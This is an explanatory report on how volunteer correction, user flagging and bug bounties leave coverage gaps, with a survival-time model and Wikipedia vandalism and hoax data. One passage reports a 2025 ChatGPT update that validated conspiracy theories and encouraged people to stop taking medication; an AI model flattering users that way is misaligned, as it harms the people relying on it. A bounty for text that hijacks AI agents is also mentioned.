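# Coverage gaps when AI oversight depends on volunteers, markets and user reports

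## What oversight by volunteers, markets and user reports is, and where it leaves gaps

Distributed oversight is checking by many people who each choose what to look at, some unpaid and some paid by result. Wikipedia depends on it for nearly everything it publishes. Developers of AI systems also depend on it. Readers propose corrections to machine-written encyclopedia pages, users report bad chatbot answers, and outside researchers collect bounties for finding flaws. Because nobody assigns this work, an error that few people see, or that few can recognise, may go uncorrected for years.

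Two false reports of deaths on Wikipedia show how much outcomes can differ. On 12 August 2026 a vandal changed the article on Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to say that he had been assassinated. Kolbe, Bri and colleagues report in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (2026) that the claim lasted 42 minutes. The page was unusually busy by then, with 22 edits that day compared with five in the whole month before, according to InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

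A musician made up Jacob Isaacson, an American composer, for a performance at a film festival in 2008. The article on Isaacson presented him as a real person and gave the date of his death as 8 September 1980. It drew less than one human view a day and stood for more than seventeen years, until an editor proposed deleting it in February 2026.

### Three forms, and why developers use them

Volunteer correction means readers fix an output or propose a fix, as they do on Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that DiResta and Robertson (2026) examine in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*.

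User flagging takes less effort. A flag is a user's report that an output is wrong or harmful, which can be as simple as a click on a thumbs-down button or a complaint on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later because so many users complained about the same behaviour.

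Payment by result rewards people who find errors and pays nothing for searches that find none. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws, such as text that hijacks a user's AI agent. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the latest increase in what the company pays for bugs. Markets work on the same principle, since a trader who thinks a claim is false can bet against it and profit if it proves false.

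Developers and platforms use volunteers, markets and user reports because there are far more outputs than they could pay people to read. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) describe expert review of social media posts as often accurate but too costly for the volume. English Wikipedia, for example, had about 5.8 million articles in 2019. At ten minutes an article, reading them all once would take close to a million hours, or about 480 working years. Chatbot answers are even harder to review, since each one is new and usually only one person sees it.

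Even a company with money to spend on reviewers has good reason to rely on users, who know things that paid reviewers don't. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) draws on earlier research in which ordinary users, through daily use of AI systems, found failures that experts had missed, especially failures that arise only in particular contexts. No fixed pool of auditors could try all the inputs that a generative system accepts. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw once people use a system in ways that nobody considered during its development.

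### Five stages between an error and its correction

For this kind of oversight to correct an error, someone has to see the output (exposure), realise that it is wrong (recognition) and tell somebody who can act (reporting). Whoever receives the report has to accept it (judgement), and then someone has to change the output (repair). A Wikipedia editor who reverts vandalism completes all five steps in about a minute. A chatbot user can complete the first three at most, and the developer has to do the other two.

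Some errors are lost at each stage between appearing and being corrected, and the losses compound. In an invented example, viewers see 90% of the errors on a service, recognise half of those they see, and report a tenth of those they recognise. Reviewers accept half of the reports, and engineers fix 90% of the errors in the accepted reports. About 2% of all the errors are corrected. If reviewers accepted all of these reports, that figure would rise to about 4%. If viewers instead reported half of the errors they recognised, it would rise to about 10%. It helps to know where errors are being lost before choosing a remedy, but a developer who only counts incoming reports can't tell how many errors go unseen, unrecognised or unreported.

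Exposure depends on traffic, the number of views an output gets per unit of time, and traffic is very uneven. According to *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021), half of the articles on English Wikipedia had fewer than 42 views in April 2019, while the 1,550 most visited, about 0.02% of the total, received a tenth of all views. Improving the report button doesn't help with pages that nobody opens. Traffic-independent review can help, because it checks outputs regardless of how many people view them, for example through a patrol of all new pages or a random audit.

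Many errors get past the people who see them. The chatbot users in *Feedback by Design* (2026) passed along answers with minimal verification when they had a deadline or when little seemed to be at stake. Viewers may also lack the expertise to spot an error. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the worry that people who know a subject may never come across the posts on X that need their knowledge. The remedies are to show viewers better evidence (a source beside the claim, a warning on a retracted paper) or to bring the output to a specialist.

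User reports also depend on people taking the time to give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, probably because they didn't want to interrupt their work.

The reporting channels themselves make it harder to report more serious flaws. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three allow anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know the channels existed. Fear also discourages reporting, at least in aviation. In interviews cited by *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), pilots in Greece worried about blame, stigma and their careers. Shorter forms and anonymity should bring in more reports, but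 recipients want enough detail to act on, and every extra field puts some reporters off.

More reports can make it harder to review them all. On Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to posts on X and other volunteers rate them, 87.7% of the notes from the first four years were still waiting for enough ratings. GitHub reorganised its bug bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Review needs more reviewers or a quicker way to sort good reports from bad. Sometimes submissions are not reviewed at all. DiResta and Robertson found 13,002 suggested edits to Grokipedia unresolved months after the site had stopped processing them.

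Correcting a single page is often easy, but copies of the error have to be corrected separately. Google's automated search panel picked up Altman's false date of death from Wikipedia and showed it to people who searched for his name. Google had to correct the panel too, and it thanked users for flagging the error, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*. A similar problem arises when one AI flaw affects several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of flaw reports don't pass them on by default, so the person who discovered the flaw has to notify every company separately.

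A coverage gap arises when the losses fall mostly on one class of outputs, so that class gets much less checking than its share of the errors or of the harm would justify. The reader is affected in much the same way whichever stage causes the losses, because an error goes uncorrected whether nobody opens the page or nobody reads its error reports.

### Few viewers, or viewers who cannot tell

Salience is how likely people are to notice an error and act on it. It can be low because few people see the output, or because viewers, however many there are, cannot tell that anything is wrong.

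Citations to retracted papers are a good example of an error that viewers cannot recognise, because the citation and the text around it look the same after the retraction as before. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,181 such citations. When an editor had added the citation before the retraction, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years. By contrast, anyone who had seen the news that day could doubt Altman's supposed murder.

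The Isaacson hoax probably suffered from both problems. Its traffic was tiny, but at one view every two days, the page would have had more than 3,000 views in the seventeen years before anyone challenged it. Some of those readers must have been as able as the editor who finally caught it. They saw a plausible biography of an obscure experimental composer, similar to thousands of others on Wikipedia, and checking it would have meant searching for sources and noticing that there weren't any. More readers help when an error is obvious and the page is obscure, but they help much less when recognising the error takes knowledge or effort that hardly any reader brings.

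Whether people act on an error they notice also depends on how likely posts about it are to spread. Dai and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's flattery was almost ideal for social media because it seemed to affect everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. A flaw that hurts a small group and makes for a boring screenshot is less likely to spread, however serious it is. Similarly, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research showing that news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became rarer, so accident lists that volunteers compile partly from the press overrepresent dramatic cases.

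### Coverage, survival time and two error rates

Coverage is the share of outputs, or of errors, that anyone checks in a given period. The two shares can differ a lot. If volunteers check 200 of a site's 1,000 pages in a week, they cover 20% of the pages, but they may cover only 5% of the errors if those pages are the cleanest. Low coverage isn't a gap in itself, because a class of pages with hardly any errors and little potential for harm can reasonably go without much checking.

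Survival time is the time between an error appearing and someone correcting or flagging it. The correction rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance per unit of time that a surviving error gets corrected. Survival times should be interpreted with care because they tend to come from errors that somebody found. Any study of Wikipedia hoaxes before February 2026 would have counted the Isaacson article as a genuine biography. Typical values can also mislead. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) found that editors catch most hoaxes quickly, but a small number survive for a long time and are cited across the web.

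How bad an error problem looks also depends on whether one counts outputs or views. The item-weighted error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, and the view-weighted error rate is the share of views that land on a wrong output. For example, a site might have 10 popular pages with 10,000 views a day each and 990 obscure pages with one view a day each. If 99 of the obscure pages are wrong and the popular ones are all correct, the item-weighted rate is 9.9%, but the view-weighted rate is only about 0.1%. If one popular page is also wrong, the item-weighted rate rises only slightly, to 10%, while the view-weighted rate rises from about 0.1% to 10%.

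Distributed oversight is good at keeping the view-weighted error rate low, at least for errors that viewers can recognise, because the most-viewed pages get the most checking. This rate may be the right measure for a site whose errors cause a little harm at each view. It is a poor guide when a single view can do great damage, as with a wrong drug dose, or when software copies pages regardless of how many people read them.

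### What an absence of flags means

A page with no errors and a page whose errors nobody flagged look the same in the record. Errors can go unflagged because nobody read the page, because readers didn't recognize them, or because readers recognized them but didn't bother to report them.

Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the mood of each follow-up message from the developers in their study. It marked about 7% of all turns as negative, roughly twelve times the share that got any rating, so users never flagged most of their displeasure. Even this measure picks up only what annoyed people, and Nam and colleagues note that a user can be perfectly satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong.

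Cities have the same trouble with complaints about potholes and fallen trees. Suppose two neighbourhoods each report ten fallen trees. One may have had ten and reported them all, while the other may have had a hundred and reported one in ten. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that analysts cannot use the data to tell these two situations apart if they discard repeat reports of the same incident.

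Liu and colleagues get around this problem by using repeat reports. The first report establishes that a tree is down. Dividing the number of further reports by the time in which people could have made them then gives an estimate of the reporting rate. If twenty fallen trees receive 25 further reports over a combined 100 days, the rate is one report per tree every four days. If that rate is constant, the average wait before the *first* report should also be about four days. With this method, they found that people in downtown Manhattan reported problems with street trees at three times the rate of people in Queens, after allowing for differences between the incidents.

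The method can carry over to an AI-written page, or to a fault that many users of a chatbot run into. It can't work when an answer appears once, to one person, or when nobody ever reports a whole class of errors. The number of reports can also change for reasons largely unrelated to the number of errors. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites work finding that, in US commercial aviation, a change in the number of accidents helps predict how many voluntary reports follow. Presumably people become more alert after a crash and less alert during a quiet year.

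To interpret an absence of reports, someone has to check places nobody was checking or measure how well the existing checkers find errors. A random audit does the first. For the second, an organisation can plant known errors, called seeded errors, and count how many are caught. If volunteers catch three of fifty seeded errors in a month, and those errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, then a month without flags is very weak evidence that the other pages are free of errors.

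## How traffic sets the time an error survives: a simple model

How long an error is likely to survive depends on how many people see it and what they do about it. A simple model of this uses three quantities. Let v be the number of views a page gets per day, and let p be the chance that any one view leads to a correction. Let r be the rate per day at which reviewers find and fix the error regardless of traffic. If a reviewer looks at the page once every 30 days on average and never misses the error, r is 1/30.

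The term p combines recognition, reporting, judgement and repair, which all have to happen after someone opens the page. If one viewer in ten recognises an error, one in ten of those reports it, and one report in ten results in a fix, then p is 0.001. The values of v, p and r in the worked examples below are illustrative, not measured.

### From views to survival time

If a page gets no review, each view leaves the error in place with probability 1 − p, so the error survives n views with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to exp(−pn), where exp is the exponential function. The page gets vt views in t days, so the chance that the error lasts t days is about exp(−vpt).

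Now add reviewers who turn up at random times, at rate r. The chance that none of them fixes the error within t days is exp(−rt). If readers and reviewers act independently, the two chances multiply:

chance of surviving t days = exp(−(vp + r)t)

The correction rate, vp + r, is constant here, so an error that has lasted a year is as likely to be corrected tomorrow as one that appeared this morning. The mean survival time is 1/(vp + r) days. Since the page gets v views a day, it gets an average of v/(vp + r) views while it is wrong. These are the misled views, though the term is a slight exaggeration because some viewers will skip the wrong sentence or disbelieve it.

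### The case for leaving obscure pages alone

If p = 0.001 and r = 0, the correction rate on a page with 10,000 views a day is 10 per day, so an error lasts 2.4 hours on average. On a page with 3 views a day, it lasts 333 days on average. Both errors mislead 1,000 viewers on average, because without review the formula for misled views is v/(vp), which simplifies to 1/p and doesn't depend on traffic.

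The best defence of distributed oversight is that volunteers check pages in proportion to their readership. An error that lasts most of a year on an obscure page then does no more damage than one removed within hours from a popular page, because about as many people see it. If that is right, survival time in days is a misleading measure of harm, and views are a better one. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) measured the effect of vandalism this way in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, by counting how many times readers opened an article while it was damaged.

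A natural experiment on the German Wikipedia gives a rough idea of how large p might be. The site advertises one article on its front page each day, and many of its readers go on to the articles it links to. Kummer (2013), in *Spillovers in Networks of User Generated Content*, compared these linked articles with similar ones that did not get the extra readers. For each advertised article, the linked articles together gained about 4,000 views and four edits, or one edit per thousand views.

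That matches the illustrative p, but Kummer counted edits of every kind, and most of those pages presumably had no glaring error to fix. The chance that a view leads to a correction might be much higher than one in a thousand for an obvious mistake, and much lower for a subtle one. It probably also depends on the kind of repair needed. In the later version of the study, *Spillovers in networks of user generated content* (Kummer, 2014), views and short edits varied with the order of the links, while more substantial edits did not. Extra readers may help correct a date but do little for a section that needs rewriting.

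### Adding a monthly check

Suppose a reviewer now checks every page about once a month, so r = 1/30. On the popular page this adds almost nothing to a correction rate that is already 10 per day. On the rarely read page it raises the rate from 0.003 to about 0.036 per day, which is twelve times as high.

| Illustrative values, p = 0.001 | 10,000 views a day | 3 views a day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean survival time, no check | 2.4 hours | 333 days |
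| Mean survival time, monthly check | 2.4 hours | 27.5 days |
| Misled views, no check | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misled views, monthly check | 997 | 83 |
| Misled views in the first year, no check | 1,000 | 665 |
| Misled views in the first year, monthly check | 997 | 83 |

The result depends on the reviewers' schedule and accuracy. If they come exactly every 30 days instead of at random, an error on the rarely read page lasts just under 15 days on average and misleads about 44 viewers, because no page goes unusually long without a review. If they come at random but miss half the errors, r falls to 1/60, and the error lasts about 51 days and misleads about 153 viewers.

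Wikipedia has a review of this kind for new articles, in which trusted editors approve each one or mark it as suspicious. Kumar and colleagues found that these editors reviewed 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. In the model, r is very high for an article's first day and then drops to nearly zero. Readers then have to catch any errors that the editors missed or that somebody added later.

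Priedhorsky and colleagues suggested extending review to every edit, with at least one person looking at each new version within seconds. English Wikipedia had about 280,000 edits a day at the time. They calculated that, at 30 seconds per edit, this would take about 28,000 people giving five minutes a day. It would also catch errors added to old articles, but reviewers would get only one chance to find each error, whereas a monthly check gives them further chances to find the ones they missed.

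### How long to count

The 1,000 misled views on the rarely read page build up over the whole life of the error, however long that is. Someone who counts for only T days should expect

v/(vp + r) × (1 − exp(−(vp + r)T))

misled views. For the popular page, a year's count is still 1,000, nearly all of them on the first day. For the rarely read page with no check it is about 665. A third of such errors are still there at the end of the year, and the other 335 misled views (on average) come later.

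The monthly check looks less useful over a shorter horizon. On the rarely read page, it prevents about 917 misleading views over the error's whole life, but only about 580 over one year. After 30 days, the unchecked error on that page has misled just 86 people, so the error on the popular page looks almost twelve times as harmful, even though both will eventually mislead the same number of people.

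The right time horizon depends on how long a site keeps its pages. If a site replaces all its pages every month and the new versions don't repeat the old errors, a one-month horizon is enough. For an encyclopedia that keeps its articles for decades, a short study will underestimate the harm from neglecting obscure pages.

### Hard errors outlast easy ones

The model's weakest assumption is that p is the same for every error. A misspelled name and an invented source don't have the same chance of correction. As the easier errors are corrected, the harder ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

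Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, work through the mathematics for populations of people, animals and machines. Suppose there are two groups with constant rates h₁ and h₂, and that the first group makes up a share s(t) of those still surviving at time t. The rate for the whole population is then

s(t)h₁ + (1 − s(t))h₂

The group with the higher rate shrinks faster, so the overall rate falls towards the lower one, even though no individual's rate has changed. In one of their examples, the biggest and most accessible oil fields tend to be found first, so finding another barrel can take more effort even as geologists get better at their work. Similarly, volunteers could get better at finding errors every year while the remaining errors take longer and longer to find.

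A page with 100 views a day might have nine easy errors (p = 0.01) for every hard one (p = 0.0001). Easy errors then last a day on average and hard ones 100 days. The average correction rate per remaining error starts at about 0.9 per day. After a week, only 9% of the errors remain, 99% of them are hard, and the rate has fallen below 0.02 per day.

The few hard errors mislead most of the viewers. In a batch of ten, the nine easy errors mislead 900 viewers in total and the single hard one misleads 10,000, an average of 1,090 per error. Putting the average p (about 0.009) into the formula 1/p gives only 111, which is too low by a factor of about ten. Estimating p mostly from quick corrections also makes the result too low.

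If popular and obscure pages have the same mix of easy and hard errors, both still have 1,090 misled views per error. But the mix does mean that high traffic offers little protection against the hard ones. According to *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), articles citing a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction had received more than 250 million views by October 2024. Such citations are hard errors, although most viewers probably never reached them.

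If p is zero, only review can remove the error. With a monthly check, such an error misleads about 90 viewers on the page with 3 views a day and 300,000 on the page with 10,000. Review is therefore most useful on popular pages when readers can't recognise the errors. This reverses the earlier result, in which readers could recognise the errors, so the check made almost no difference to the popular page and was most useful on obscure ones.

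### When low traffic is harmless

Low traffic adds no harm of its own, and the defence of distributed oversight holds, if all of these conditions are met:

- An error on a rarely read page has as good a chance of correction per view as an error on a popular one.
- The readers of every page include some people who are able and willing to correct it.
- Rarely read pages don't contain so many errors that their misled views add up to a large total.
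- Each misled view does about the same, fairly small, amount of harm.
- Errors do harm only by misleading the people who view the page.

The first condition could fail in either direction. People who look up an obscure enzyme may know their subject better than people who look up a film star. But obscure subjects are harder to check, and a hoaxer who wants to avoid notice will choose one. If p on the page with 3 views a day is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, an error lasts about nine years and misleads 10,000 viewers on average.

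The second condition can fail even on a very busy page. In January 2006 somebody deleted the whole text of Wikipedia's article "Message", then the top Google result for that word. The page stayed empty for 35 hours, and Priedhorsky and colleagues estimate that it got 120,000 views in that time. Any reader could see that an empty page was wrong, but the researchers suggest that the tens of thousands of people who saw it may not have included any Wikipedia editors. For those readers and that error, p must have been far below 0.001. With p = 0.001, the chance of getting through 120,000 views without a correction is exp(−120), which is too small for bad luck to explain the delay, even if this was the worst case out of millions.

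Priedhorsky and colleagues also found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often people edited it. This fits poorly with a model in which corrections are proportional to views. It doesn't refute the model, since most edits aren't corrections and Kummer's experiment shows that extra readers do bring some extra edits to the same pages. But it suggests that p varies a great deal from page to page, and that a site can't infer from heavy traffic alone that a page has readers who will fix its errors.

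The number of pages matters for the third condition because the model equalises the harm per error, not the harm per page or per reader. In the sample of ordinary new articles that Kumar and colleagues compared with hoaxes, 85% got fewer than ten views a day. Imagine a site with 10 pages that each get 10,000 views a day and 990 that each get 3, where each page gains a new error once every ten years and p is 0.001. In the long run, the popular pages produce 1,000 misled views a year and the rarely read ones produce 99,000. That is about 9% of all views of the rarely read pages, compared with almost none of the views of the popular ones.

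Views are also an imperfect measure of harm for errors such as a wrong drug dose. Priedhorsky and colleagues concede that a single fact may have enormous value to the one reader who needs it, and a single error must likewise be able to do one reader enormous harm. Sometimes an error harms the person it describes rather than a reader. For months in 2005, Wikipedia's article on the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The damage to his reputation depended on who read the article and what they did next, and the number of views is a poor measure of both.

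Copying breaks the last condition. Kumar and colleagues mention "Jar'Edo Wens", an Aboriginal god whom a hoaxer invented on Wikipedia. The name inspired a character in a science fiction novel, and at least one nonfiction book listed him as a real god. In each case, one reader was enough to spread the error. Software that copies pages on a schedule makes the problem worse, especially for obscure pages, because the number of copies depends on how many days the error lasts. If a program copies every page once a month, the illustrative error on the page with 3 views a day gets into about 11 copies before a reader gets it fixed. The equivalent error on the popular page has about one chance in 300 of being copied at all.

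### Predictions to test

If errors are alike and there is no review, an error on a page with ten times the traffic should survive a tenth as long, and the mean number of misled views should be the same at every level of traffic. With review, survival times on the least-read pages should level off near 1/r, and misled views should be lowest on those pages. The correction rate should stay constant as errors age. If it falls, either the errors differ in difficulty or some early form of review, such as Wikipedia's patrol, has stopped.

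Kumar and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that a hoax gets a constant expected number of views before someone catches it. Their reason was that hoaxes that survived longer had more views in total, but this can happen even when the hypothesis is true. If every hoax had exactly 3 views a day, one that happened to last twice as long as another would collect twice as many views. A fairer test of these predictions would sort pages by their daily traffic and compare the average number of misled views in each group.

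Another difficulty is that studies often begin with errors that have already survived for some time. Kumar and colleagues, for example, analysed traffic only for hoaxes that had lasted at least a week. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) uses an imaginary drug trial to show why this is a problem. Half the patients have an undiscovered genetic risk that makes them five times as likely to die in any short period, and the drug halves everyone's death rate. At one point in the trial, 27% of the surviving patients on the drug have the genetic risk, compared with 12% of the surviving patients not on the drug. The drug has kept more of the vulnerable patients alive, so among survivors it looks less effective than it is.

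Low traffic has the same effect on errors as the drug on patients. Suppose doubling a page's traffic doubles the correction rate of every error on it, and errors differ in difficulty as much as the patients differ in risk. At the same point, the surviving errors on the busier page would seem to disappear only about 1.4 times as fast as those on the quieter one. The distortion is smaller when the errors differ less, but a weak relationship between traffic and survival among long-lived errors still doesn't show that traffic matters little.

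Bartlett and colleagues suggest comparing the share of errors that survive to a chosen time instead, such as the share still present 30 days after they appeared. The count has to include errors that nobody has yet corrected, which is hard with natural errors but easy with seeded ones. Researchers can also use seeded errors to estimate p directly, by dividing the number of reader corrections by the number of views the errors received while they were up. If 50 seeded errors get 20,000 views in total and readers correct 10 of them, p is about 0.0005 for errors of that kind. Repeating the exercise would show whether p varies with the popularity of the page or the difficulty of the error.

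## How long vandalism and hoaxes last on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, so researchers can see when an error appeared and when someone removed it. This makes it useful for testing the simple model, in which the correction rate stays constant as an error ages and errors mislead the same number of people at every level of traffic. Neither prediction fits the data well. Editors remove most vandalism and most hoaxes within minutes or hours, often before any reader sees them. The few that get through can last for years, even on pages with many readers.

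### Damage measured in views

Priedhorsky and colleagues looked for vandalism and other damage in the history of English Wikipedia between September 2002 and October 2006. They used reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. If the comment on a revert mentioned vandalism or showed that the editor had used an anti-vandalism tool, they counted the versions it removed as damaged. They found about 2.1 million incidents this way.

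The researchers had no record of how often people viewed each page in those years, so they estimated it from a month of server logs from spring 2007. They scaled each article's traffic back in time, allowing for the growth in Wikipedia's total traffic and number of articles. The method assumes that an article's popularity relative to other articles hardly changed, which won't be true of a page about a passing news story.

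By this estimate, 188 million of 51 billion views were of damaged pages, or about one in 270. Editors repaired 42% of the incidents of damage within a single view, but 11% lasted beyond 100 views, 0.75% beyond 1,000, and 0.06% (1,260 incidents) beyond 10,000.

The average incident therefore got about 90 views. If readers made all the corrections, and every error had the same chance p of correction at each view, p would be about 1/90. The last column of the table shows how many incidents would have lasted beyond each number of views under these assumptions.

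| Incidents lasting beyond | Estimated from the records | Expected if p is always 1/90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 view | 58% | 99% |
| 100 views | 11% | 33% |
| 1,000 views | 0.75% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 views | 0.06% | practically none |

Real incidents are far more unequal than they could be under the model. Some of this must come from differences in p. Patrols probably add to it, because even if an editor checks every new edit within ten minutes, a bad edit gets almost no views on a quiet page and dozens on a busy one.

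A small minority of incidents causes much of the harm. The 11% that lasted beyond 100 views must have received at least 47% of all damaged views, because the other 89% had at most 100 views each, or about 100 million in total.

To test the method for finding damage, three judges examined 676 reverted versions by hand. They agreed with 77% of the method's damage labels (its precision), and the method had found 62% of the versions they considered damaged (its recall). Many of the false alarms were disputes in which editors called each other vandals. False alarms matter most among the extreme cases, since they made up eight of the nine incidents with more than 100,000 estimated views. The ninth was the blanked "Message" article, which people normally edited only about once every 19 days despite its heavy traffic.

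Even the recall of 62% is an overestimate, because the judges looked only at versions that somebody had later reverted. Their sample left out damage that nobody noticed and damage that an editor repaired by rewriting the sentence.

Most of the damage was also fairly obvious. In a sample of 308 incidents, a majority of the judges found nonsense in 53%, offensive text in 28% and misinformation in 20%. They often disagreed about misinformation, which all three saw in 28 incidents and only one saw in another 64. If people looking for damage disagree this often, ordinary readers will presumably miss much of it, and the quick repairs mostly reflect how editors handle obvious damage.

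### The longer an error lasts, the longer it is likely to last

For *Study of vandalism survival times*, Cobb (2009) searched the histories of 100 random English Wikipedia articles for the most recent clear case of vandalism in each. Only 25 articles had any. Editors had corrected 23 of these cases, in a median time of four minutes, but the slowest correction took 106 days. The other two cases were still there when Cobb looked, one of them after more than two years.

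Cobb found that the chance of vandalism lasting at least t minutes fell roughly in proportion to t^−α, where α is between 0.25 and 0.40. The correction rate is then α/t, so vandalism that has lasted ten days is corrected at a tenth of the rate of vandalism that has lasted one day. Vandalism of any age has a 76% to 84% chance of reaching twice that age.

A curve of this shape has no finite mean, which is why Cobb recommends the median. The median is useful for describing a typical case but less helpful for judging harm, since a site could cut its median from four minutes to two without removing months-long vandalism any sooner.

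Cobb concluded that about 10% of vandalism lasts for months or years, but with only 25 cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Readers of The Signpost, the volunteer newspaper that published the study, pointed out that sampling random articles instead of random edits gives too little weight to pages that vandals attack often. They also noted that recording only the latest incident on each page misses older ones. If someone added a lie to a biography a year ago and someone else added an obscenity yesterday, Cobb would have recorded only the obscenity.

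The same pattern appears in a much larger sample. Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 hoax articles that editors had flagged and deleted. They measured how long each hoax survived from when a patroller checked the new article to when somebody flagged it. The correction rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

| Time since patrol | Hoaxes not yet flagged | Correction rate per day since the previous row |
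|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 55 |
| 1 day | 8% | 0.23 |
| 1 week | 6% | 0.05 |
| 1 month | 4% | 0.02 |
| 1 year | 1% | 0.004 |

A newly patrolled hoax has about a 1% chance of lasting a year. If it survives the first day, it has a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

Differences between hoaxes explain at least part of this. Patrollers catch the crude ones at once, and those that remain look more like real articles. On average, the text of lasting hoaxes was nearly twice the length of genuine articles. They had fewer links and less formatting than genuine articles, but much more of both than hoaxes that were caught quickly.

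Readers are also poor at telling surviving hoaxes from genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles and asked them to pick the hoax in each pair without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust articles that were well formatted. A computer program scored 86% on the same pairs. It could use evidence that isn't on the page, such as what else the author had edited and how many other articles had mentioned the subject before the page existed.

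### Traffic gives weak protection against hoaxes that pass the first check

Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between daily views and survival time was −0.23, where −1 would mean that a hoax with more views always disappeared before one with fewer, and 0 would mean no relationship. The relationship should be much stronger if readers were catching these hoaxes.

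Even if the simple model were exactly right, chance would keep the correlation well away from −1, by an amount that depends on how much traffic varies between hoaxes. The median hoax in this group had 3 views a day, 14% had more than 10 and 1% had 100 or more. With roughly that spread, the same p for every hoax and no review, the correlation should be between −0.6 and −0.75. Starting the count after a week doesn't change this calculation, because under these assumptions each hoax's correction rate is constant over time.

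So the simplest version of the prediction, that hoaxes get about the same number of views before removal however busy the page, is wrong, and a site can't count on traffic to even out the harm. More readers may still help to catch any particular hoax. Busy pages lose their easy hoaxes quickly, so the ones left after the first week are harder to spot, and patrols remove some hoaxes regardless of traffic. Both effects would weaken the correlation between traffic and how long hoaxes last.

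Kumar and colleagues counted 375 hoaxes with more than 1,000 views and 24 with more than 10,000. Longer-lived hoaxes had more views in total. That alone is compatible with the model, but together with the weak correlation it suggests that a hoax with 100 views a day often lasts nearly as long as one with 3, and so misleads many more people. The usual worry about distributed oversight is obscure pages, and these may well hold most of the surviving hoaxes. But the most harmful hoaxes, measured by views, are those that readers of busier pages fail to recognise.

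Hoaxes that survived a week had a median of 3 views a day, only slightly below the 3.5 for ordinary articles created on the same days. This suggests that a week of exposure to readers did not remove most of the higher-traffic hoaxes, unless hoaxes start out with more traffic than other new articles.

### Patrols and bots catch most errors early

The people who catch errors in the first few minutes are mostly patrollers rather than ordinary readers. Nine in ten hoaxes in the sample were flagged within an hour of patrol, which in practice means that the patrollers caught them.

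Other volunteers watch the list of recent changes, which shows every edit to every article. Cobb credits them with the very fast corrections in his data, which were more common than the rest of his curve would predict. They probably also made many of the repairs that Priedhorsky and colleagues saw within one view. A page with 3 views a day is viewed about once every eight hours, which gives these volunteers plenty of time to fix the damage before a reader sees it.

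Bots, or automated editing programs, do the same job faster. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that the chance of a page view landing on a damaged page rose about fourteenfold between 2003 and 2006, after adjusting for changes in how editors described their reverts. Individual incidents weren't lasting any longer than in 2004, so the cause was probably more damage. The chance then dropped sharply after June 2006, when anti-vandalism bots came into wide use. The data end that October, and the researchers warned that it was too early to know whether the improvement would last.

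Better evidence comes from four outages of ClueBot NG, one of the busiest anti-vandalism bots on English Wikipedia, in the first half of 2011, each lasting days or weeks. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) compared these outages with periods when the bot was running and found that edits took almost twice as long to revert without it. People reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages, but they eventually reverted the ones they had missed.

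In the simple model, a doubled survival time means that the correction rate halved, so the bot had been contributing about as much as everyone else combined. This estimate is rough because bots and people are good at catching different things. The outages show that Wikipedia's other checks could replace the bot, though slowly. They don't show whether readers or patrollers made most of those corrections, or whether obscure pages took longest to correct.

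Patrollers seem to rely partly on how an article looks. Kumar and colleagues found that genuine articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes looked even less like typical Wikipedia articles than real hoaxes did. A careful hoaxer can exploit this reliance. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, was so elaborate that editors gave it "good article" status, which it kept for about five years until someone exposed the hoax in 2012.

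### Errors planted on purpose

In 2004 the academic Alexander Halavais made 13 false changes to 13 Wikipedia pages to see how long they would last. According to CommerceNet, which quoted his plan, he meant to leave them for about two weeks and expected most to survive. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours. Some were quite subtle. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) mentions false claims that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that the film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for editing.

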